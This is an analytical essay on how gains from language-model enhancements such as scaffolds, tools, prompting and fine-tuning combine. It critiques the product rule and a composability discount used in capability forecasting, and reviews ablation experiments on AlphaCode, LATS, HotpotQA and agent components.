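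| Technique added | What it changes | Problems solved | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 6.7% | |
| Masked language modelling | The model also learns to fill in hidden words | 6.6% | −0.1 |
| Tempering | Training adjusts how sharply the model favours its likeliest next token | 7.7% | +1.1 |
| Tags and ratings | The training text states each problem's topic and difficulty | 6.8% | −0.9 |
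| Value conditioning | The training text states whether each solution is correct | 10.6% | +3.8 |
| GOLD | Training concentrates on solutions the model already finds likely | 12.4% | +1.8 |
| Clustering | The system groups programs that behave alike and submits one from each of the ten largest groups | 12.2% | −0.2 |

With all six techniques, a model of 300 million parameters solved 7.5% of the problems, more than a larger model solved without any of the techniques. The larger model took about 6 times as much compute to train, so the six techniques together have a compute-equivalent gain of more than 6x. The starting system already used two other enhancements, data augmentation and filtering.

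Each technique's gain or loss in the table depends on which techniques were added before it. Value conditioning gained 3.8 points just after tags and ratings had lost 0.9. Both techniques add labels to the training text, so the tags may have prepared the model for the more useful label, or they may do nothing and value conditioning would have gained as much without them. Clustering looks useless when added last, but it might have helped if added first, before the other five techniques had improved the candidates. Six techniques allow 64 combinations and 720 orders, and the table covers seven combinations in one order.

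A table like this can't test the product rule either, because the factors for its steps always multiply to the factor for the overall improvement. Among the fully enhanced models, 6.5 times the compute added 4.7 points. If plain models improve at the same rate, value conditioning is worth 4.5x, GOLD 2x and tempering 1.5x, while the other three are worth a little less than 1x each. The six factors multiply to about 9x, which is also what the overall improvement of 5.5 points converts to, because the six changes in points must add up to 5.5.

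AlphaCode's developers also varied the number of candidates. With all the enhancements in place, the 300-million-parameter model with a million candidates beat a 9-billion-parameter model with a thousand, so a thousandfold increase in sampling gave a compute-equivalent gain of over 100x. The combined gain from the six techniques stayed above 6x with 10,000, 100,000 or a million candidates, so heavy sampling didn't make them worthless. It may still have reduced their gain, because 6x is only a lower bound and the true figure could have fallen from, for example, 20x to 7x.

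WebGPT reports even less about what each of its enhancements contributes. OpenAI gave GPT-3 a web browser and fine-tuned it on about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser to answer questions. It also trained a reward model on people's preferences between answers and used it to pick the best of several. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, a 760-million-parameter model gained more from the combination than from growing to 175 billion parameters. Davidson and colleagues therefore put the combination's compute-equivalent gain above 220x.

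The reported figures don't show how much of the 220x gain came from answer selection. Dividing by the roughly 13x reported for browser training alone would leave 17x, but the 13x comes from a different set of questions and measures the effect of eight times as many demonstrations, rather than the effect of having a browser. On TruthfulQA itself, there are results only for the plain model and the full package. The 220x may also be inflated, because plain models may gain little from scale on this benchmark. Consistent with this, InstructGPT's smallest model beat the largest plain one there.

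### A prediction that seemed to come true

Lifland and colleagues found one published case in which the product looked almost exactly right. It tested GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. They estimated a gain of 4x for ReAct, a prompting format in which the model alternates between reasoning and actions such as looking something up, and 400x for LATS, the tree-searching agent. They had assumed that LATS more or less replaced ReAct, so that using both would add little. But the score for the combination converted to a gain of about 1,848x, compared with a product of 1,600x.

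They concluded, with the caveat "if we are interpreting correctly", that the two techniques compose very well. This case influenced the discount they apply to products of gains in general.

The match is less impressive in percentage points. All these gains were calculated by assuming that plain models improve by 15 points for every tenfold increase in compute. On that scale, 4x is 9 points, 400x is 39 points, and their product, 1,600x, is 48 points. The actual combined gain, 1,848x, is 49 points. The test had 100 questions, so the difference is one question.

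Multiplying the gains for LATS and ReAct may also be circular. The 400x that Davidson and colleagues give for LATS is a gain over ReAct (71% against 32%), so multiplying it by ReAct's own gain would produce roughly the total gain however the techniques interact, as with the steps for AlphaCode.

Lifland and colleagues seem to have reached their 400x by a different route. The first version of *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023), which introduced LATS, gives the original scores as 51% for Reflexion, 61% for LATS and 71% for the best version of LATS. Lifland and colleagues credit these three with gains of 29, 39 and 49 points, which fits a plain score of 22% in every case. So their 400x is based on the gain from 22% to 61%, while the other 400x is based on the gain from 32% to 71%, and both gains are 39 points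 by coincidence.

The calculation doesn't test the combination of LATS and ReAct, though it isn't circular in the way one might suspect. LATS uses ReAct prompts to choose its actions, so the 61% for "LATS alone" already includes ReAct, and the prediction counts ReAct twice. The extra 10 points in the best version, which the calculation attributes to ReAct, came from adding chain of thought.

The baselines don't match either. ReAct's 9-point gain comes from a different paper, on an agent called FireAct. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, plain prompting and ReAct both scored 32%, so ReAct's CEG there was 1x. Plain GPT-3.5's HotpotQA scores in the two papers differ by about 10 points, which corresponds to nearly 5x in compute on the assumed curve.

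The last 10 points also have an odd source. In the best version, the model first tries to answer by reasoning alone and switches to ReAct if the test environment marks its answer wrong. In a later version of the paper, LATS solved 62% of the questions with chain of thought, 63% with ReAct and 71% with one after the other. If the two had failed independently, the combination should have solved about 86%. Apparently both failed on many of the same questions.

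### Four scores from one paper

Zhou and colleagues published enough results for a better test, although they didn't present them as one. Their method, LATS, combines two ideas. It acts, observes the result and reflects on failures, as Reflexion does, and it searches a tree of possible steps, as the earlier method RAP does with a similar search algorithm but no outside feedback. Plain chain of thought uses neither idea. The four methods give four scores per benchmark, all for GPT-3.5 and from the later version of the paper. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short programming problems.

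| Benchmark | Chain of thought | Reflexion | RAP | LATS | LATS if the points added up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | 46.9% | 68.1% | 63.1% | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| MBPP | 54.9% | 70.0% | 71.4% | 81.1% | 86.5% |
| HotpotQA | 34% | 51% | 60% | 63% | 77% |

On a log-linear curve, multiplying gains is equivalent to adding points, so the last column shows what the product rule predicts. The prediction is almost exactly right on HumanEval, 5 points too high on MBPP and 14 points too high on HotpotQA. At 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, the HotpotQA shortfall gives an interaction ratio of 0.12, so the product is more than eight times too high. The slope is uncertain, and a different one would change the size of this error, but the product would still be too high on any log-linear curve.

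An ablation in the first version of the paper is further evidence of overlap. Reflection added 19 points to ReAct when the agent had no tree search, but removing reflection from LATS lowered the score by only 5 points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that search and reflection help with some of the same questions, which is the simplest cause of overlap.

This is still thin evidence. With 100 questions, each HotpotQA score has a standard error of almost 5 points. A comparison of four independent scores would have a standard error of about 10 points. The error should be somewhat smaller when every method answers the same questions, but a shortfall of 14 points could still be partly luck. RAP also only approximates a version of LATS without feedback. The good result on HumanEval depends on the shape of the curve. On the S-shaped curve that Lifland and colleagues fitted to plain models' HumanEval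 scores, the interaction ratio is about 1.6 instead of 1.

The same paper shows how much the result can depend on how a team combines two techniques. Replacing chain of thought with ReAct, which adds the ability to look things up, lowered GPT-3.5's score on HotpotQA from 34% to 32%. Making the same change within Tree of Thoughts, a simpler search method, lowered the score from 55% to 39%. Within RAP it fell from 60% to 54%, and within LATS it rose from 62% to 63%. Adding the separate effects would predict a 2-point drop in all three cases. Zhou and colleagues attribute the poor results to the difficulty of adapting a search method to a task that involves actions. They designed LATS for that purpose and made only simple adaptations of the other two, so a team that favoured Tree of Thoughts might have found a better way to combine it with lookups.

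### Two trade-offs in a board game

Villalobos and Atkinson found the near-perfect combination in Hex for agents modelled on AlphaZero, which use a neural network to search through possible moves. They asked how far a developer can trade training compute for compute per move while the agent plays equally well.

Training compute could be traded against inference compute in two ways: the agent can search more positions per move, or the developer can change the balance between the size of the network and the amount of training data. A chart for Hex shows that the two techniques together covered a range close to the sum of their separate ranges. The paper illustrates the principle with round numbers, which are not measurements from the game: if each technique saves 1 order of magnitude (OOM), both together save 2, or 10 × 10 = 100 as multiples. The measured range for search in Hex is up to 1.6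 OOMs of training compute. The figure for the other technique, 1.2 OOMs, comes from a scaling law for language models.

This result is weaker support for multiplying CEGs than it sounds, because the two ranges can add up perfectly even when there aren't two gains to multiply. Each range is measured from one extreme of an exchange to the other, whichever direction saves training compute. More search saves training compute but uses more compute per move, while a smaller network trained on more data does the reverse. Villalobos and Atkinson point out that the second exchange can't save training compute for current language models, since developers already train them with close to the minimum. The definition of a CEG also assumes compute-optimal training. For a model trained that way, changing the balance between network size and data brings no gain, so the combination has the same CEG as search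 alone.

In Hex, the amount of training compute that search can replace also depends on the agent's skill. For weak agents, 1.6 OOMs more compute per move replaced about 1 OOM of training. For strong agents, 1.1 OOMs more per move replaced 1.6 OOMs of training. Close to perfect play, search could no longer be traded for training, because more training alone no longer brought a network to that level. A forecaster who measured the gain from search at one skill level and multiplied it by other gains at another level would therefore get the wrong answer, even if the enhancements didn't interact.

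### How much chain of thought is worth

An interaction ratio divides by the separate gains, so it is only as reliable as the estimates of those gains. Even for a technique as familiar as chain of thought, the two estimates from Davidson and colleagues mostly differ by a factor of 4 to 8.

The higher figure, about 9x, comes from PaLM's results on two sets of school mathematics problems and a set of questions about sports. Chain of thought gave a gain of over 67x on a puzzle about joining letters from several words, and less than 9x on the other mathematics and common-sense benchmarks.

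The lower estimate is based on newer models with 52 and 175 billion parameters. The usable results range from 1.2x on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, to 2x on HellaSwag, a test of predicting how a passage continues.

This estimate also has weaknesses. It uses only two models per benchmark and assumes that both trained on the same amount of data. Its one unusable result is on AQuA, the most mathematical dataset, where chain of thought should help most and did raise the larger model's score by more than 10 points.

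HotpotQA results are another check. Chain of thought added 2 points to plain GPT-3.5 in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues and 5.6 points in the FireAct paper. At 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, these gains are equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.4 and 2.4. The lower estimate looks closer to the truth, at least for question answering.

Suppose a team measures a 5x gain from a tool and a 30x gain from the tool together with chain of thought. If the team takes 9x for chain of thought from the PaLM results, the product is 45x and the two techniques overlap, with an interaction ratio of 0.67. If it takes 1.5x from the newer models, the product is 7.5x and the techniques compound, with a ratio of 4.

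## Estimates that discount the product by judgement

Forecasters estimating the gain from a whole stack have very few measured interaction ratios, so they have to guess how much to take off the product. The most detailed guess is in a draft that Lifland and colleagues posted in March 2024. SaferAI wanted to assess the risk from models whose weights (the trained parameters) are public or might be stolen. Outsiders can keep adding new tools, prompts and scaffolds to such a model for years, so the draft estimates how the combined gain from all known enhancements grew between 2020 and 2023. Lifland and colleagues warn that the draft contains a lot of guesswork, and they posted it to get comments before running experiments.

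### Discounts within one kind

Lifland and colleagues use the five kinds of enhancement from the 2023 survey. They estimate each enhancement's gain on an "average task" by roughly adjusting the published figures. For example, they put the gain from WebGPT's browser at 20x for answering questions and count the browser as useful in two of five groups of tasks. They therefore give it 20 × 2/5 = 8x. Since the aim is to multiply the gains, it would be more natural to average them in orders of magnitude. If the browser adds nothing in the other three groups, that gives 20^(2/5), or about 3.3x.

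They then take the enhancements of each kind in order of date and multiply a running total by each new gain. Before each multiplication, they raise the smaller of the total and the gain to an exponent between 0 and 1, which they call composability.

| Total so far | New enhancement | Exponent | Discounted total | Plain product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT's browser, 8x | RETRO, which looks up passages similar to the text it is predicting, 2x | 0.2 | 8 × 2^0.2 = 9x | 16x |
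| Both of these, 9x | Toolformer, 7x | 0.3 | 9 × 7^0.3 = 16x | 63x |
| Worked examples in the prompt, 26x | Chain of thought, 3x | 0.5 | 26 × 3^0.5 = 45x | 78x |

The exponent is the share of the smaller gain, measured in OOMs, that counts toward the combined gain. Toolformer's 7x gain is 0.85 OOMs, so an exponent of 0.3 reduces it to 0.25 OOMs, or a factor of 1.8. An exponent of 1 gives the product rule, and an exponent of 0 leaves only the larger gain.

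Lifland and colleagues set the exponents by judging how similar the techniques are. RETRO gets 0.2 because it does much the same job as WebGPT's browser. Toolformer gets slightly more because it has some tools that WebGPT lacks. Majority voting gets 0.9 because they see little overlap between it and the other ways of choosing an answer. LATS's gain of 20x is larger than the running total of 7x for scaffolding, so they discount the total instead, which gives 20 × 7^0.4 = 44x rather than the plain product of 140x.

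These estimates don't discount a gain that was measured on top of another enhancement. They put the gain from a verifier trained on every step of a solution at 5x over an ordinary verifier, and multiply the full 5x by the ordinary verifier's 20x.

The draft doesn't explain a jump in its running total for data enhancements. The total starts at 30x for InstructGPT. The next entry, fine-tuning on puzzles that the model wrote itself, has an exponent of 0 and should leave the total at 30x, but the draft lists 134x. A missing entry with a gain of 20x and an exponent of 0.5 would produce this number. Minerva might be that entry, since it came out between the two and the draft mentions it elsewhere without listing it, but this is a guess. Without the jump, the final total for data would be 38x instead of 169x.

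### One constant for all five kinds

The final totals are 169x for data, 161x for solution choice, 45x for prompting, 44x for scaffolding and 16x for tools. To combine them, Lifland and colleagues sort them from largest to smallest, call them C0 to C4, and choose a constant M between 0 and 1:

total = C0 × C1^M × C2^(M²) × C3^(M³) × C4^(M⁴)

They wanted the total to be at least as high as the largest gain from any single kind, with diminishing returns from the rest. They chose 0.6 for M, which makes the five exponents 1, 0.6, 0.36, 0.22 and 0.13. The product is then 169 × 21 × 3.9 × 2.3 × 1.4, or about 45,000x.

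They also placed the enhancements on a timeline, calculated the total at each date and fitted a straight line to its OOMs. The table gives the slope of that line for the four values of M they tried. The draft does not give the totals, which come from putting the five final figures into the formula.

| M | Combined gain in late 2023 | Growth in OOMs per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 169x | |
| 0.3 | about 1,200x | 0.6 |
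| 0.45 | about 5,700x | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | about 45,000x | 1 |
| 0.8 | about 2.4 million x | 1.6 |
| 1 (plain product of the five totals) | about 860 million x | |

Lifland and colleagues call values of M from 0.3 to 0.8 defensible, but the combined gain is about 2,000 times larger at 0.8 than at 0.3. Moving from 0.45 to 0.6 multiplies it by eight. Differences in slope compound over time, so four years at 0.6 OOMs per year gives a factor of 250, while four years at 1.6 gives a factor of 2.5 million. The unexplained jump in the data total matters less than the choice of M, since removing the jump lowers the result at M = 0.6 from 45,000x to about 19,000x.

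Even the last row is far below the plain product of all the gains listed in the draft, because the five totals already include the discounts within each kind. Multiplying those gains with no exponents gives about 47 trillion. Some discount is clearly necessary if the separate gains are roughly right.

### Where 0.6 came from

Lifland and colleagues had two reasons for a low constant. First, some combinations take too much compute to run, at least for people who don't have a lot of it, and few papers report a large stack in a way that lets anyone measure its CEG. Second, published gains come from tasks on which the technique did well, so they may not carry over to other tasks. Their one reason for a high constant was that the product rule seemed to work for LATS and ReAct on HotpotQA, but that calculation counts ReAct twice. They weighed these points subjectively, tried several values on a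 few combinations, and took the median of what seemed right. They also drew on the exponents they had already chosen within each kind.

The two reasons for a low constant concern cost and inflated inputs, which have little to do with whether enhancements overlap. M therefore corrects for overlap, cost and inflated inputs together, so even a perfect measurement of overlap wouldn't give the right value. Someone who replaced the published gains with careful new measurements would have to raise M, because the inputs would no longer be inflated.

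The correction for inference compute is also incomplete. The draft defines a post-training enhancement as one that raises inference compute by no more than 100 times, but verification (200 times) and LATS (about 160 times by the draft's estimate) each exceed that limit on their own. Lifland and colleagues say their exponents substantially overestimate the gain from combined enhancements at a fixed level of compute. They expect the enhancements they missed or couldn't quantify to roughly offset this, but they give no calculation to support it.

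The four scores that Zhou and colleagues published for each benchmark provide a rough check on the exponents. On a log-linear curve, the exponent is the share of the smaller gain, in percentage points, that remains in the combination, whatever the slope of the curve. On HumanEval, reflection alone added 21.2 points, tree search alone added 16.2, and the two together added 36.9. The combination therefore kept 15.7 of tree search's 16.2 points, which gives an exponent of 0.97. The same calculation gives 0.64 on MBPP and 0.18 on HotpotQA.

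The average of these three happens to be 0.6, which is weak support for M because both techniques are of the same kind and the HotpotQA test is small. The spread is more informative. If the same pair of techniques can have an exponent of nearly 1 on one benchmark and 0.2 on another, a single exponent for the "average task" can be badly wrong for the particular task a risk assessor cares about.

### What the formula leaves out

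With exponents between 0 and 1, the formula can lower a product but never raise it, so it rules out compounding. A reader who replied to Lifland and colleagues gave the plausible example of a language model that can query AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. The combined system is more powerful than either one alone. Allowing exponents above 1 wouldn't let the formula represent compounding between enhancements whose separate gains are 1x. The formula also can't represent two techniques that do worse together than the better one does alone.

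Across kinds, the discount also depends only on rank. Tools get the harshest exponent because their total, 16x, is the smallest, and adding the whole set of tools raises the combined gain by a factor of 1.4. If better tools brought their total to 50x, they would move up to third place and push prompting and scaffolding down, and the combined gain would rise from 45,000x to only 54,000x. Tools may compound strongly with a scaffold, but the discount does not account for this because their exponent is the same for every partner. Within a kind, an exponent can at least be chosen for each newcomer, and the step-by-step verifier was given different exponents for different partners.

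The result also depends on how the forecaster sorts the techniques into kinds. If one kind with a total of 100x is split into two kinds with 10x each, the formula gives 10 × 10^0.6 = 40x for the same techniques. This matters in practice because some techniques, such as LATS, fit more than one kind.

### The ceiling, and the case for raw scores

Lifland and colleagues also expect a limit on how much any stack of enhancements can improve a given model. They think nobody could find enhancements that make GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much training compute, so they conclude that GPT-2's maximum gain on this task is below 4 orders of magnitude.

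The formula has no term for the base model, so it can't include such a limit. It does have a ceiling, but an arbitrary one. With M = 0.6, five kinds of enhancement worth 10x each combine to 200x, and an unlimited number of them would combine to only 316x, whether the base model is GPT-2 or GPT-4. With the draft's actual totals, the formula gives 4.7 OOMs. For GPT-2 on competitive programming, that would exceed the limit the draft had just proposed.

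The figure of 4 OOMs is doubtful, because GPT-4 also benefited from better training methods. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that better methods in the main training run were worth another factor of 5 to 50. A model trained with GPT-2's methods would then need 5 to 6 OOMs more compute than GPT-2 to match GPT-4, and the thought experiment would rule out only gains above that. In a footnote, Lifland and colleagues ask whether a CEG allows for changes to the training process or only for more chips, and expect that with only more chips, the numbers would soon become very high. The thought experiment makes a good case that a ceiling exists and depends on the base model, but it doesn't show where the ceiling is, and it could be far below GPT-4's level.

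Problems like this led them to doubt the CEG as a measure, because a very high value may mostly reflect a flat baseline curve. They give the example of tasks that require acting on the internet. A GPT-6 (hypothetical at the time) without internet access would probably do worse on these tasks than GPT-4 with access. The CEG of internet access is then enormous or undefined, and is a poor guide to how capable the connected model is.

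They tentatively recommend that future work should mostly measure and forecast raw performance, especially over long periods, and keep the CEG for small changes. For stacks this seems right. A team that has tested a stack already knows its score, and converting the score to a CEG only adds the errors of the baseline curve. But raw scores stop at 100%, and they can't be compared between benchmarks, which was the reason for inventing the CEG. A forecaster who hasn't tested the stack also needs a rule for predicting its score from the separate scores, such as adding the points or assuming independent repairs, though such a rule is easier to test with raw scores than with CEGs.

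They proposed a test that holds the base model fixed and runs a benchmark with every combination of enhancements, which is simple in principle. They were surprised that nobody had published such experiments, and noted that code for many of the techniques was freely available. They don't appear to have published any since.

### How later forecasts combine gains

Outside pressure for such forecasts continues. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' safety policies, gives one policy 25% for its treatment of post-training enhancements and suggests forecasting exercises to justify the policy's assumptions. But the forecasting models of 2025 and 2026 don't use the composability formula. They multiply training compute by a single factor for all better methods, without a discount.

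MacAskill and Moorhouse discount the product most openly. They multiply yearly growth of 4.5x in training compute by 3x for more efficient training, and round the result down to 10x. They then multiply by another 3x for post-training enhancements, an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic, and conclude that capabilities improve as if training compute were growing by more than 30x per year. In a footnote, they limit the claim to marginal contributions. The inputs are complementary, so a forecaster can't extrapolate from growth in one of them alone over many orders of magnitude.

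The 3x covers every enhancement that came into use during the year. Whoever estimates it has to allow for overlap between prompts and tools, and the number doesn't show how they did so. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* contains a similar judgement. Epoch AI attributed about 35% of progress to software. Anson Ho, a researcher there, informally put the share at about 50%, apparently to allow for post-training enhancements. If these are shares of the orders of magnitude and compute grows by 4.5x per year, going from 35% to 50% raises software's contribution from about 2.3x to 4.5x per year, so the enhancements are worth about 2x per year.

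Economic models of AI automation use a similar product. *GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, tracks hardware efficiency and software efficiency separately. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), both GATE and Davidson's earlier Full Takeoff Model multiply software efficiency by training compute to get effective compute. This is consistent with the warning against multiplying the gains from separate enhancements, which came from a survey Davidson also led, because software efficiency is a single factor for all the enhancements combined.

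Lifland is one of the people behind the AI Futures model, which partly follows his earlier advice by starting from measured performance. It extrapolates the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. The time horizon is the length of task an AI model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The AI Futures model then adjusts the trend for changes in compute and for AI systems speeding up AI research. It does not combine a list of prompts and scaffolds. In a 2026 update, AI Futures still considered the METR trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding, despite its flaws.

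Becker, another author of the SaferAI draft, took a related approach with Whitfill and Snodin in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). They assume that the time horizon depends only on A × C, where C is training compute and A is a multiplier for all algorithmic progress, including post-training. They estimate that each tenfold rise in A × C makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. They use this to infer the growth in A × C from the growth in measured horizons, then divide out the growth in compute. This gives growth in A of about 3.5x per year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2x to 37x.

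A is a residual, so the product of A and C matches the past by construction. But the product relies on the assumption that better methods are worth the same factor at every scale, which can fail. Whitfill and colleagues checked whether horizons grow with compute at the same rate in two families of models with different training methods, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single slope fitted both fairly well over about four OOMs of compute, with some flattening at the top. They consider this consistent with the assumption but not decisive. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) drops the assumption and makes the CEG a function of compute, f(C), which neither a constant multiplier nor a fixed exponent can represent.

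These aggregate rates avoid the problem of combining enhancements because every new model in the data already comes with a stack of them, and its score reflects any overlap or compounding. But the rates describe new models with new enhancements, while SaferAI had asked about adding new enhancements to an old model. For that, a forecaster would need to know which part of A an existing model could still gain.

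The aggregates suggest that the composability formula overestimated the gains. At M = 0.6, it implies that post-training enhancements alone improve by 10x per year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the same figure as its best guess for all software progress, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. The 10x figure is also well above the 3x that MacAskill and Moorhouse use for the enhancements. Even M = 0.3, the lowest value in the draft's sensitivity test, implies 4x per year.

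## Controlled experiments on combined enhancements

When researchers hold the model fixed and switch enhancements on and off, the gains from techniques that do the same job usually overlap. Compounding is less common and tends to shrink when researchers repeat the measurement. The result can also depend on the base model, because an elaborate scaffold may be too hard for a weak model to use and unnecessary for a strong one.

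These experiments report scores rather than compute, but scores can still show the direction of an interaction. The interaction, in percentage points, is the gain from using both enhancements together minus the sum of their separate gains. If the baseline score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, multiplying compute-equivalent gains is the same as adding percentage-point gains. A negative interaction then means the enhancements overlap and a positive one means they compound, whatever the slope.

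Plain models may instead follow an S-shaped curve, on which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the log-odds. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. Going from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, while going from 50% to 51% raises them by only 4%. On this curve, the sign of the interaction in log-odds shows whether the enhancements overlap or compound. If the interaction has the same sign in points and in log-odds, the conclusion is the same on both curves.

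### Three experiments with all four scores

In *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026) had an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 translate 400 graduate-level theorems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. They tested all eight combinations of access to drafts from a specialist translation model, error messages from the Lean compiler, and search results for Lean symbols. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and two language models agreed that it kept the theorem's meaning.

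*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components: tools, planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each component is a block of text in the prompt, and the tools block lets the agent search for information. The agents ran on the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and answered 100 questions from HotpotQA. The results are F1 scores, which give partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

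*Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization* (Soylu, Potts and Khattab, 2024) combined two automatic methods on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One searches for worked examples that raise the score when added to the prompt, and the other fine-tunes the model on its own successful answers. In the table, "both" means fine-tuning followed by prompt search.

| Enhancements A and B | Model and task | Neither | A | B | Both | Interaction, points | Interaction, log-odds |
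| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compiler feedback, symbol search | GPT-5.2, faithful translation | 19.75 | 61.25 | 33.0 | 62.0 | −12.5 | −0.66 |
| Expert drafts, compiler feedback | GPT-5.2, translation that compiles | 26.25 | 30.25 | 91.5 | 93.5 | −2.0 | +0.09 |
| Tools, reflection | Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 4.7 | 28.4 | 5.0 | 21.2 | −7.5 | −0.45 |
| Tools, reflection | Llama 3.1 70B, HotpotQA | 10.1 | 36.9 | 7.9 | 44.1 | +9.4 | +0.57 |
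| Planning, tools | Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 4.7 | 1.0 | 28.4 | 20.4 | −4.3 | +1.15 |
| Prompt search, fine-tuning | Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | 17.2 | 33.8 | 22.9 | 33.0 | −6.5 | −0.39 |
| Prompt search, fine-tuning | Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 40.3 | 46.4 | 40.7 | 48.3 | +1.5 | +0.06 |

The clearest overlap is between compiler feedback and symbol search. Search added 13 points on its own, but less than 1 point when the agent already had compiler feedback. Both tools use the same installed copy of Lean, so the compiler's error messages already contain much of what a search would find. Search did reduce the agent's calls to the compiler by 30%.

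The −12.5 points may somewhat overstate the overlap between feedback and search. GPT-5.2 without tools answered in one attempt, while every other combination ran in a loop of up to 24 steps. If the loop helps by itself, both separate gains include its effect, and adding them counts it twice. The four combinations with expert drafts all ran in the loop, and they still show an interaction between feedback and search of −9.75 points, or −0.48 in log-odds, so most of the overlap remains.

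The number of runs in a full design grows quickly as components are added. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes a smaller design that tests 8 of the 16 combinations of four components. The 8 are chosen so that pairwise interactions don't distort the estimated effect of any single component. But we can't tell the interaction between any two components apart from the interaction between the other two using only the 8 scores.

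### When the two scales disagree

In two rows of the table, the interaction is negative in percentage points, which suggests overlap, but positive in log-odds. Expert drafts raised the compilation rate of translations by 4 points without compiler feedback and by 2 points with it. In log-odds, the drafts helped slightly more with feedback, because the same gain in points is a larger gain in log-odds near 90% than near 30%. Both interactions are well within the error expected from 400 theorems, so the data are consistent with no interaction.

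The disagreement is larger for planning and tools on the 8-billion-parameter model. Planning lowered the score by 3.7 points without tools and by 8 points with them, but it divided the odds of success by nearly 5 without tools and by only 1.5 with them. The product rule would therefore overestimate the combined gain on a log-linear curve and underestimate it on the S-shaped one.

This example depends on very few answers. The agent with planning alone scored 1.0 on 100 questions, equivalent to one correct answer. Two more correct answers would reduce the log-odds interaction from 1.15 to almost zero. The scales are most likely to give conflicting results when scores are close to 0% or 100%, which is also where a few answers change the log-odds most.

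### Small and large models

Reflection lowered the score of the small Llama model with tools by 7 points and raised the score of the large one by 7 points. The interactions between tools and the other three components also changed sign. The last column of the table below uses averages over ten random seeds for the small agents with tools. The agents without tools and all the 70-billion-parameter agents ran once.

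| Component combined with tools | 70B, one run | 8B, one run | 8B, ten-run averages with tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reflection | +9.4 | −7.5 | −4.3 |
| Planning | +6.1 | −4.3 | +2.6 |
| Memory | +2.5 | −13.2 | −3.4 |
| Structured reasoning | +2.3 | −11.9 | −7.0 |

The interactions in each column are less independent than they look, because all four use the same score for tools alone. For the small model, that score was 28.4 in the first run and 23.3 on average, so the unusually high first run exaggerated every overlap. For the large model, the score may be too low, since it was the second lowest of the 16 combinations that include tools. If the true score is 4 points higher, about the usual variation between runs of the small model, the interaction with reflection falls to 5.4 points and the ones with memory and structured reasoning become slightly negative.

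Liu also reports compounding on the small model between structured reasoning and reflection. Each alone lowered the score of an agent with tools, but together they did little harm. The interaction between them was +12.6 points in the first run and +4.5 in the ten-run averages. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no effect in either direction, scoring 39.6 with tools alone and 39.8 with all five components.

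In other experiments, a scaffold usually adds less when the starting point is stronger. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of multi-agent system, using the same tools, prompts and compute budgets. Across 260 configurations, the effect of using several agents ranged from an 81% improvement on financial analysis to a 70% loss on a planning task. Extra agents tended to lower performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The paper's statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in performance but identifies the best arrangement for 87% of held-out cases, which suggests that choosing a good combination is easier than predicting its score.

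Whether instructions help depends on the kind of model as well as its strength. According to *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), instructions that repeat a reasoning model's own deliberation make the model perform worse, because it has to reconcile the two. Instructions that divide the work into separate phases helped the reasoning model but hurt GPT-4.1-mini on all eight questions.

A model of middling capability might gain most from a scaffold, since it can follow the instructions and still needs them. Consistent with this, *It's Not the Capability* (2026) found that sensitivity to the scaffold doesn't rise or fall steadily with capability. But the result comes from one run per condition on 24 tasks, so a success rate of 58% has a 95% confidence interval from 37% to 78%. One of the models also used extended thinking throughout, which could explain the pattern equally well.

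### Fine-tuning, prompts and retrieval

Fine-tuning and prompt search show no consistent interaction. Soylu and colleagues published scores with neither method, each alone and both together for eight pairs of model and task. On HotpotQA, the interaction was −6.5 points for Mistral and Llama 3 but +1.9 for Llama 2. On GSM8K, it stayed within 1.5 points of zero. On iris classification, it was +6 for Mistral and +10 for Llama 3, but the test set had only 50 flowers.

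The order of fine-tuning and prompt search can matter more than the choice of techniques. On the iris task, Mistral scored 57% with prompt search alone, 67% when fine-tuned before the search, and 31% when fine-tuned after it. Changing the order lowered the interaction from +6 to −30 points. An interaction ratio for "fine-tuning and prompting" therefore needs a description of how the developer combined them.

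Soylu and colleagues conclude that the two methods "work better together", since a strategy using both came first in seven of nine cases. This is a weaker claim than saying that their gains compound. If method A alone adds 10 points, method B alone adds 10 and the two together add 12, the combination is the best option even though the gains overlap heavily.

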